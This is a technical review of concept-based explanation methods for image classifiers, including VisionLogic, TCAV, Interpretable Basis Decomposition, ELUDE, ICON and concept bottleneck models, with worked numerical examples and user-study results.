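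Some features helped to explain many classes. The procedure selected one ConvNeXt feature for at least 1% of the training pictures in 534 of the 1,000 classes, and it selected one Swin feature that often in 327. It is hard to think of an everyday concept that would help to identify half of ImageNet's classes. The procedure selected other features in only a few classes, and these are better candidates for a one-to-one match with a concept.

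### What the blur test shows

The researchers tried the third stage on 100 pictures per network and found a region for 274 of 276 features in ViT and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. The regions were large. The median region covered 24% of the picture for ViT and 46% for ResNet-50, and a region that covers almost half of a picture rarely isolates a single part of an animal.

Geng and colleagues also ran the search with randomly placed rectangles of about the same size. For ResNet-50, these switched off 105 of the 129 features, or 81%, compared with 90% for the guided search. The successful random rectangles were larger, with a median of 61% of the picture, so many probably covered the relevant part by accident. The heat maps help to find smaller regions, but passing the test is weak evidence that a region is the right one.

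The test is also easier to pass in pictures where the feature's activation starts just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, an activation of 1.6 needs to fall by only 0.1, which might happen if almost anything nearby is blurred, while an activation of 6 has to fall by three quarters. Comparing the drop with the drops from blurring other areas of the same size would be more informative than checking whether the activation crossed the threshold.

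Blurring creates a second problem, because a photograph with a blurred rectangle looks unlike the pictures the network learned from. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may switch off because of the blur itself rather than the missing tail. Realistic edits like those Klotz and colleagues made to bird pictures would reduce this problem.

One can also trace a feature to the picture without altering anything. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their classifier, FaCT, from layers that together act as a single weighted sum for any given picture. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the contributions of features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and each feature's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. However, this requires a special network, and adding the autoencoder reduced accuracy by up to three percentage points. The weights also change with the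 picture, so the pixel contributions don't directly predict what would happen if the tail were missing. Blurring the tail tests this, although imperfectly.

### When one feature covers several concepts

Feature 1878 in ResNet-50 responds to fox ears and to the tops of churches. Geng and colleagues suggest that it may respond to their triangular shape, an interpretation similar to the V-shape interpretation of 4e:55. As in the bird study, people can name the feature separately for each picture, so they don't have to decide what ears and church tops have in common. VisionLogic adds a tested region to support each name.

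Several features can also respond to the same concept. For example, features 1878 and 170 both respond to fox ears. If both are selected for a picture and both regions show only the ears, we can add their contributions to estimate how much the ears mattered through these two features.

Testing is difficult when a feature responds to several things in the same picture, such as the squirrel's tail and paws. Blurring each one separately would help, but the two drops in activation may not add up to the drop from blurring both. If either part alone is enough to activate the feature fully, blurring only one changes nothing, so both would appear unimportant.

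Blurring a region also doesn't show which of its properties matters. Blurring a fox's ears removes their shape, fur and colour at once, so the result would be the same for a feature that detects ears, triangles or orange fur. The test couldn't settle the dispute over 4e:55 either, because blurring a cat's face should switch the unit off under both interpretations.

Someone still has to name what the regions show. Geng and colleagues named them by looking for patterns across many pictures, and, as in the bird study, other people might choose different names. Knowing each feature's exact contribution doesn't remove this difficulty. When FaCT misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found four features that contributed to both scores. They described two of them as "person with shirt" and "limbs", but an automatic naming method labeled the same two "rugby"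 and "flexible".

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Geng and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people understand a classifier. They recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the screening, and compared VisionLogic with CRAFT and ACE.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduces ACE, a method that looks for concepts in pictures of one class. ACE cuts the pictures into segments at three levels of detail, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then ranks the groups by how often the class score would rise if a picture's activations moved slightly towards those of the group. The explanation is made up of these groups, not single features, and for police vans the top groups included tyres and police logos.

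People easily recognised ACE's groups. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less on names, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. ACE's developers also tested their concepts by removing them, and removing the five most important changed more than 80% of the classifier's correct answers. Geng and colleagues criticise concept discovery for often relying on correlations, but this test connects a concept to the classifier's decision. VisionLogic's test connects a region to one feature.

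The study followed a design from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants looked at pictures with explanations and the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times, with 5, 10 and 15 training pictures. Each person saw one type of explanation and worked on one of three tasks. A fourth group saw uninformative maps of eye-catching areas, and a fifth saw no explanations. The utility score is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations.

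| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

In the husky task, which tests whether people can detect a bias in the classifier, average accuracy was about 85% with VisionLogic and 68% without explanations. People did significantly better with VisionLogic than with any of the four alternatives. With otters and beavers, they did significantly better with VisionLogic than with ACE and CRAFT, but not than with no explanation (p = 0.16). With foxes, there were no significant differences, and people scored slightly lower with each type of explanation than with none. The evidence that VisionLogic is better than no explanation therefore comes from one task, in which 30 people used it and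 25 had no explanations.

The otter task replaced a leaf-classification task whose pictures are no longer available, and which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as hard for non-experts. The otter task left little room for improvement, because people without explanations already predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84% of the time after seeing five otters and beavers. They probably recognised the animals and assumed the classifier had too. In the original husky task, the classifier got half of the test pictures wrong, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so this strategy is much less effective there.

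*Sparks of Explainability* also reports that uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier, and concludes that a wrong explanation may be worse than none. In Geng and colleagues' study, people shown these maps scored lower on two tasks than people shown no explanation, but the differences were not significant.

The results favour tested regions over ACE's groups and CRAFT's learned directions. They are weaker evidence on whether to explain decisions directly in human concepts, because ACE and CRAFT also get their concepts from the network's activations. No participants saw the contributions of concepts that people had chosen and labelled in advance. Participants also worked from pictures, so the study doesn't test the names the researchers gave to features.

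### Other tests with people

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable features were on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated FaCT's learned features much higher than the network's single units, in both early and late layers. Showing which pixels contributed to a feature raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. For one feature that responded to upward-facing curves, the increase was 2.5 points, apparently because people couldn't tell from whole photographs that it was responding to the curves. However, the ratings measure whether people feel they can see a meaning, so someone who confidently sees the wrong one might rate a feature just as highly.

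In the user study for *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, 100 people rated labels for 60 units. They judged how many of the concepts in each label fitted the unit, and how precise and relevant to the task those concepts were. All the labels described the units' highest range of activations, so the ratings don't cover moderate activations.

*ConEx* (2026) uses a task that could also test VisionLogic's regions. Its 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five candidates from the same class. They also used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. With VisionLogic, the same task would show whether people can recognise a feature from its regions in other pictures, and whether they would give it the same name.

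## Explaining a trained classifier directly in labelled concepts

VisionLogic finds a region for each feature, but someone still has to name what the region shows. Researchers can avoid this step by collecting pictures that people have labelled with concepts such as "striped" or "sofa" and measuring how these concepts relate to a classifier's decisions. This doesn't require retraining the classifier.

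TCAV tests whether a classifier's score for a class is sensitive to a concept, Interpretable Basis Decomposition divides that score among concepts, and ELUDE tests how well concept labels alone predict the classifier's outputs.

### How sensitive "zebra" is to stripes

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they:

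1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. Calculate for each zebra picture whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

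The fourth step uses a derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations on picture x, h is the later layers that turn them into the zebra score, and v is the CAV. The gradient ∇h gives how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra pictures might give these results:

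| Picture | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The size of S(x) makes no difference, only its sign.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect.

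"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compared how much "striped" and other textures mattered when GoogLeNet classified zebras. In one layer, "dotted" also had a high score, but it failed the significance test. Among the concept activation vectors (CAVs) that passed, "striped" was always the most important. The method also found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons, although neither concept was one of the network's classes. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that the network was sensitive to arms.

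A TCAV score measures how often more of a concept would raise the class score, not how much the concept contributes to it. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes means that more stripes would raise the zebra score at least slightly in 90% of zebra pictures, but stripes could still account for very little of the zebra score. The TCAV score also describes a whole class. S(x) is calculated for a single picture, but it measures the effect of adding stripes, which may be zero if the existing stripes have already had their full effect.

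TCAV is least informative in the layer that feeds directly into the class score. The class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient, and therefore the sign of S(x), is the same for every picture. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1.

### What else a concept direction contains

Striped things in photographs often stand on grass. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to grass, and the zebra score depends only on the grass unit, with a gradient of (0, 2). If the striped pictures have average activations of (1, 0.5) and the random pictures (0, 0), the direction from the random pictures to the striped ones is (1, 0.5). S(x) is then 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 for every zebra, so "striped" gets a perfect TCAV score even though the zebra score doesn't depend on the stripe unit.

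The significance test can't detect this bias because it replaces the random pictures but keeps the striped ones, so the bias appears in all 500 runs.

Kim and colleagues found such associations in their own CAVs. When they learned a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, possibly because CEOs may wear pinstriped suits. They suggest sorting pictures this way to look for biases in the pictures used to learn a CAV.

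The choice of example pictures can change a CAV almost completely. In the study that explained "hockey arena" in two different ways, Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned CAVs for 32 concepts from each of the two collections of photographs. The cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". Yet the CAVs detected their concepts well in the collections they were learned from.

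These results are compatible because a layer has hundreds of units, so many boundaries can separate the same two sets of pictures. A CAV can therefore detect rocks reliably without being the network's own direction for rocks. The collections also differed in content, with dogs in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other.

A CAV can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept, as *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically. Kim and colleagues had already proposed replacing the random pictures with pictures of related concepts as a partial solution. If both sets contain the same amount of grass, grass can't help separate them. *ConEx* similarly contrasts each concept with image regions that show other concepts.

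*ConEx* also replaces the trained classifier with the average activation on pictures with the concept minus the average on pictures without it. It cites earlier work in which this difference of means was more robust than a trained classifier. The results in *Probing the Probes* (2025) are more mixed. It flipped pictures, removed their colour, added noise or replaced their backgrounds, and measured how much the concept's activation changed. All the methods were fairly robust, but CAVs based on the difference of means became less so as the number of training examples grew from 10 to 250. They still detected and located their concepts equally well, so good detection doesn't guarantee that a CAV ignores the background.

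### Different scores from the same network

Running TCAV twice with the same concept pictures can give scores of 0.7 and 0.5, because the random pictures differ. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments on pictures, text, tables and mixed data agreed with this. The TCAV score depends on the CAV but doesn't necessarily become more stable as N grows.

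This is because TCAV counts only the sign of each S(x). If a concept has no real effect on a picture's score, S(x) fluctuates around zero. Using more random pictures makes the fluctuations smaller, but about half the values are still positive. In the layer before the class score, where all pictures share one gradient, the TCAV score would jump between 0 and 1.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

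score = average of Φ(S(x)/τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the uncertainty of S(x), measured as a standard deviation, and Φ converts the ratio S(x)/τ(x) to a number between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.1 becomes 0.58 and a sensitivity of 1 becomes 0.98. Under the paper's assumptions, each of these numbers is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A neutral concept now gives values spread around 0.5 instead of zeros and ones.

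Kim and colleagues dealt with the instability by averaging over many runs. Schnoor and colleagues show that a version of their score has the same average with about a third less variance. Their analysis, together with experiments on ten attributes and ten species from CUB, favours using all available pictures to learn one good CAV instead of dividing them among many poorer ones.

This makes TCAV more repeatable but not more accurate about what the network uses. In the grass example, a larger sample would only make us more confident that the network relies on stripes. Repeating the runs many times can also make a very small effect statistically significant. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference from 0.5 is highly significant but hardly helps to explain a decision.

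Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise work by Nicolson and colleagues, which found that the direction for a concept differs from layer to layer, overlaps with the directions for related concepts, and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. A TCAV result therefore applies to a particular layer and a particular set of examples.

### Dividing a class score among concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, use concept directions to calculate contributions. Their method works on the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of activations. They rewrite the class's list of weights, w, as a sum of concept directions and a residual:

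w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

Each q is the direction for one concept, each s is a coefficient, and r is whatever the concepts can't reproduce. Suppose the class is "living room", with w = (3, 2, 1), and the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "sofa" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "table". The best coefficients are 1.5 and 2.5, because

1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 2, 0).

The residual is (0, 0, 1). A picture with activations (2, 1, 3) has a score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 11, which now divides into three parts:

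| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 1.5 × (1 × 2) | 3 |
| Table | 2.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) | 5 |
| Residual | 1 × 3 | 3 |

The explanation is that the table contributed 5 points, the sofa 3, and something unnamed the other 3. The parts always add up to the score, apart from a class-specific constant, so we can see how much this method leaves unexplained.

Zhou and colleagues learned directions for 660 objects and parts from the pixel labels in Broden. For each class, they added concepts one at a time, choosing whichever left the smallest residual. They allowed only positive coefficients because people find negative concepts such as "not sofa" harder to understand. In one picture of a living room, the wall contributed 24.8% of the score, the sofa 9.3%, the table 6.25% and the residual 40.2%.

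The residual averaged 65.9% for scene classification with ResNet50, so living rooms were not an unusually difficult case. The 660 concepts failed to explain most of what the network did. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a vast list of concepts might not bring the residual to zero, because some decisions may depend on visual patterns that match no natural human concept.

A small residual can also be misleading. In a layer with 512 units, any 512 independent directions, even random ones, can reproduce every list of weights exactly if negative coefficients are allowed. Restricting the method to a few positive coefficients makes such a fit less likely. Repeating the calculation with the same number of random directions could show how much of a small residual is due to the concepts.

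Concept directions can overlap, which makes the contributions less certain than they appear from the exact arithmetic. In the example, a picture with activations (1, 0, 0) lies exactly in the direction of "sofa". Its score is 3, but only 1.5 points are attributed to the sofa. The other 1.5 go to the table, because the table's direction also includes the first unit. The contributions also depend on which concepts are on the list. Without "table", the coefficient for "sofa" would be 3 instead of 1.5, and the sofa's contribution in the first picture would double from 3 points to 6, although neither the picture nor the network had changed.

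An odd concept in an explanation is therefore hard to interpret. For one picture of a crosswalk, "airplane" contributed to VGG16's correct answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. But the "airplane" direction may also respond to tarmac and painted lines, in which case the network used a sensible clue that the explanation mislabelled. Labels for single units have the same problem, since they can also fit some pictures and not others.

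Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared these concept explanations with heat maps and with explanations based on units that Network Dissection had labelled. On average, they found the concept explanations more reasonable for all four networks tested. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the network.

### Predicting the network from labels alone

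*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses labelled attributes instead of concept directions. It first fits a weighted sum of the labels to the network's answers, as in the 37-concept explanation of the bedroom, with a penalty on the weights to keep the number of attributes small. Because each label is only 1 or 0, it can't carry hidden information about grass or tarmac, as a direction can. The labels may still correlate with other things in the photographs.

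Six attributes were enough to predict whether a scene classifier would call a picture indoor or outdoor. Positive weights favour "outdoor":

| Sky | Tree | Building | Ceiling | Wall | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.14 | +1.44 | +0.87 | −0.61 | −1.32 | −1.59 |

Leaving aside any constant, a room with a wall, a floor, a ceiling and sky visible through the window scores 2.14 − 1.32 − 1.59 − 0.61 = −1.38, so the prediction is "indoor".

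Attributes did much worse on tasks with more classes. The table shows how often ELUDE predicted the network's answer correctly.

| Task | Attributes alone | With unlabelled features added |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | Not needed |
| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% | Over 75% with 8 features |
| 200 bird species | 26.6% | Over 80% with 32 features |

The target was below 100% because even a weighted sum of all the network's last-layer features, fitted on the same photographs, matched the network's answers only 97.7% of the time on the first task and 78.0% on the second. With 16 groups, the attributes identified 99% of the pictures that the network labelled "home or hotel", which were common in the collection, but none of those it assigned to seven other groups. With the full set of 365 scenes, the attributes never predicted 46 of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than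 25 times.

(The ELUDE paper compares these results with a figure of 65.9% explained by Interpretable Basis Decomposition. This figure is in fact the average residual, the part left unexplained.)

The unlabelled features in the last column come from the network. After predicting as much as it can from the attributes, ELUDE finds the few directions in the last layer that most improve the prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues inspected the pictures that activated these directions and recognised some patterns, such as castle-like buildings and bowling alleys, which people could label and add to the list of attributes. Other directions seemed to mix several concepts, so the problem of naming features remains, but for eight features instead of hundreds.

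ELUDE fits the labelled attributes first. If it fitted both parts of the explanation together, it could copy the network's own last layer and ignore the labels. But fitting the attributes first also credits the attributes with everything they can predict, including answers the network reached by other means. For example, if the network recognises bedrooms by their lighting, ELUDE can still explain these answers by the presence of a bed.

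### Measuring what is missing

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a classifier's decisions unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection and propose a measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess)

A_network is the network's accuracy, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. To find A_concepts, the method first measures how strongly each region of a picture activates each concept direction. A small additional network approximates the original layer from these measurements alone, and the rest of the classifier runs on that approximation. The resulting accuracy is A_concepts. If a classifier for 50 animals is 90% accurate, guessing gives 2%, and A_concepts is 68%, completeness is (68 − 2)/(90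 − 2), or 0.75.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts because a concept may be useful only in combination with others. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if a picture has stripes or water but not both, and each is present in half of all pictures, independently of the other. Knowing about only one of them doesn't help predict the output, so {stripes} and {water} each have a completeness of 0, while {stripes, water} has a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues note that TCAV may miss such concepts because it assumes that moving towards a concept has a simple effect on the score.

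ConceptSHAP divides the total completeness among the concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the concepts in every possible order and averages how much each one increases completeness. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, B alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.9. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. B adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its share is 0.35. Stripes and water would each get 0.5.

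High completeness doesn't prove that the named concepts are sufficient, because their activations can carry more information than their names suggest. For example, the values for "grey" in each of 49 regions could reveal the outline of an elephant. The additional network can use that outline, but a person who knows only that the picture contains grey can't. Completeness also measures how many answers are correct, not how many match the classifier's, so a set of concepts could have a completeness of 1 even if the additional network makes entirely different mistakes from the classifier.

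Residuals from different methods are not comparable. In the living room example, the residual was 3 of 11 points, or 27% of the score. Under a measure that counts matching answers, the same decision would be fully explained if the next class had 7 points, because the 8 points from the sofa and table would still be enough for "living room" to win, but unexplained if the next class had 9.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

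Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's features. They measured success with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The score is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it.

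The concepts were much harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition relied on most to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Each of the ten scenes examined had at least one important concept that was harder to detect than the scene.

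Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they consider necessary for a correct explanation. But a network can combine many weak clues into a reliable answer. If eleven independent clues each point to the right one of two classes 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. A network could similarly recognise bathrooms from uncertain evidence of a toilet, tiles and a mirror without detecting any of them well. The paper's results also depend on the labelled photographs, since a rare or inconsistently labelled attribute is hard to learn even if it is easy to see.

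The finding rules out the simplest interpretation of these explanations. If the network has only weak evidence of a toilet, it is misleading to say that it recognised a bathroom because there was a toilet.

### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts usually leaves a smaller residual but gives people more to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which listed concepts were present in photographs and predict which of four classes the network had chosen. The concepts they marked determined the explanation's score for each class. A comparison group saw example pictures from each class instead of concepts.

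| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the explanations would predict the answer correctly if people marked the concepts correctly, so the errors came from people missing concepts or marking ones that weren't there. Even with eight concepts, people did little better than those who saw only examples, and they took longer.

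Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how well each matched the network. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. The recognition figures suggest a lower limit, at least when people have to find the concepts themselves. A program that marks the concepts would remove much of the work of finding them but add its own mistakes.

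This limit is difficult to reconcile with the residuals. Interpretable Basis Decomposition left 65.9% unexplained, even with 660 concepts to choose from. To save space, an explanation could show only the largest contributions and combine the others into one number. It would then need to report that number separately from the part of the score that no available concept explains.

### Present in the network but not used

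A rule based on beaks can match the answers of a classifier that uses only eyes, because beaks and eyes nearly always appear together. Agreement can be high even without such a connection. Suppose a classifier and a rule each distinguish zebras from horses with 90% accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of pictures and wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. This happens because both are usually right, even if the rule uses stripes and the classifier uses grass. Pictures that the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because a rule that also predicts those mistakes has probably captured something about the classifier.

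Finding a concept in a layer is no better as evidence that the classifier uses it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin cancer classifier that had never seen a picture with a microscope lens in it, and so couldn't have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma. They inserted an artificial lens into test pictures, mostly ones that showed melanoma, and used several methods to measure how important the lens was to the classifier. CAVs gave the lens a high importance score. A linear probe (a classifier that tries to detect a concept from a layer's activations) gave it a higher score the more strongly the lens was correlated with melanoma. As with stripes and grass, these methods attributed the effect of the melanoma to the lens.

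The paper's own method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome that the network is meant to predict. It calculates what share of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. If two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger relationship. ICON gave the unused lens less than 1% in the last two layers. In networks that had learned to rely on the lens, its share of the importance assigned to the listed concepts rose to as much as 43%.

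ICON also reports how much of the variation in a network's answers no concept explains. For a network that estimates people's age from brain scans, age itself explained about 77% of the variation, and 22% remained unexplained. A linear probe on the same network ranked employment status, sex and household income highly, but two independent tests found no clear evidence that the network depended on any of the three beyond their connection with age.

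ICON's rule for dividing shared credit is a convention. If a network uses both stripes and grass, and the two nearly always appear together, ICON may assign almost all the credit to one of them. This reduces false alarms, as the researchers intended, but it can hide a weaker concept that the network also uses. ICON also detects only linear relationships, so part of the unexplained share may come from listed concepts that the network represents nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues recommend treating ICON's results as hypotheses for further tests.

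They ran such a test on a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. ICON's results suggested that the network mainly detected people's sex. The researchers then trained a new network on people selected so that sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 60.0% for the original network and 50% for guessing. This supports ICON's result, although it concerns a different network.

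### Changing the concept in the picture

No statistical method can separate two concepts that always occur together. Editing the picture can. Suppose every zebra photograph has both stripes and grass, and every other photograph has neither. Editing creates the two missing combinations:

| Picture | Zebra score |
|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 10 |
| Stripes, grass removed | 9 |
| Grass, stripes removed | 4 |
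| Neither | 3 |

The original photographs show only that stripes and grass together add 7 points. In the edited ones, removing the stripes from a complete picture subtracts 6 points and removing the grass subtracts 1. Like covering a bird's beak, this measures a concept's contribution regardless of how the network computes it, and doesn't require a concept direction.

Kim and colleagues used a simple version of this test to check TCAV. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom, and varied how often the word was wrong from one network to the next. They then removed the words and measured the networks' accuracy. All four still recognised cabs well, so they had relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks differed in how much they relied on the word. TCAV's results closely matched both findings. When 50 people judged from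 heat maps whether the picture or the word had mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

This was an easier test for TCAV than most real cases. The researchers learned the direction for each word from pictures in which they had scrambled everything except the word, so the direction contained little information about cabs or cucumbers. Pictures of stripes with no hint of animals or grass are much harder to find.

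Rane and colleagues made a stricter comparison using a simulator that draws simple pictures and can change one property at a time. With these changes as the standard, they measured how much of the total importance each method assigned to the wrong concept. In the layer before the class score, ICON misassigned 22% and the best of the other methods misassigned 39%. The researchers had deliberately left one relevant property unlabelled, so the methods could account for it only through its connection with the outcome.

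As with blurred regions, contributions measured by editing don't always add up. If the zebra score is 10 only when both stripes and grass are present, and 3 otherwise, removing either one lowers the score by 7. The two contributions total 14, although removing both also lowers the score by only 7. An explanation could divide the 7 points equally between stripes and grass, as ConceptSHAP would, or report that a score of 10 requires both.

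Editing a picture can also change more than the intended concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using image generators to make versions of a picture with and without a concept, but a generator that removes a zebra's stripes may also change its outline or the light. Klotz and colleagues had to check their edited bird images for this reason, and some faulty pairs probably remained. Some concepts can't be removed separately, because a picture of a beach without sand or water no longer shows a beach.

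Editing pictures also becomes impractical when the list of concepts is long. Testing every combination of 8 concepts takes 256 versions of each picture, and 32 concepts would take more than four billion. Researchers can reduce the work by using TCAV, Interpretable Basis Decomposition or ICON to find a few concepts that might matter, then editing only those.

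## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

An ordinary classifier doesn't have to use concepts that people have names for, so researchers must check afterwards whether it did. A concept bottleneck model does have to use them, because it predicts a list of named concepts from the picture and then chooses the class from that list alone.

Classifiers that decide through named concepts are older than today's neural networks, which soon became more accurate than those early classifiers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a modern network can be built this way with little or no loss of accuracy.

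### From picture to concepts to class

The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the picture, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values and ŷ is the predicted class. The first part, g, is a neural network with one output per concept. In the bird classifier, the second part, f, is a weighted sum for each species, so each concept's contribution to a species' score can be calculated exactly. An explanation through features and a direct concept explanation are then the same list of numbers, provided each output stands for the concept in its name.

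Training requires pictures with labels for both the class and the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concept labels from pictures, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predictions instead of the true labels.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising the sum of the error on the class and the error on the concepts.

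For joint training, the sum is:

loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L measures the error on the class y, and Lⱼ measures the error on concept j, whose true value is cⱼ. The constant λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. If λ is close to zero, the network can use its concept outputs for anything that helps predict the class. If λ is very large, the result approaches the sequential version.

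The researchers tested the models on the 200 bird species in CUB, using 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded the severity of arthritis in the X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Training | Wrong species | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
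| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not make knee grading less accurate, which makes sense because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. For birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

The bird models got about 3% of the yes-or-no attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. But Koh and colleagues had replaced each photograph's labels with the majority labels for its species. If most crows in the collection had black wings, every crow got the label "black wing". A network could therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species and giving the attributes assigned to it.

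### Correcting a concept by hand

Since the class depends only on the concept values, a person who spots a wrong value can replace it and run the second part again. Here is an invented example in which the model has missed a bird's red shoulder:

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for crow | Weight for red-winged blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Red shoulder | 0.1 | −2 | 4 |

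The score for "crow" is 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 and the score for "red-winged blackbird" is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, so the model answers "crow". If someone changes "red shoulder" to 1, the scores become 2 and 7, and the answer changes to "red-winged blackbird". None of the methods for explaining a trained classifier allows this correction, because an ordinary network has no separate value for "red shoulder".

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the stored labels. For knees, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy rose little until they corrected several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours. The bird results are optimistic because they depend on people never misjudging an attribute.

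Corrections worked best in the independent models, whose second part had learned from true concept values. In one joint model with a small λ, replacing all the predicted knee concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. If the outputs contained only what their names suggest, the true values should have made the grade more accurate.

### What a value of 0.63 can carry

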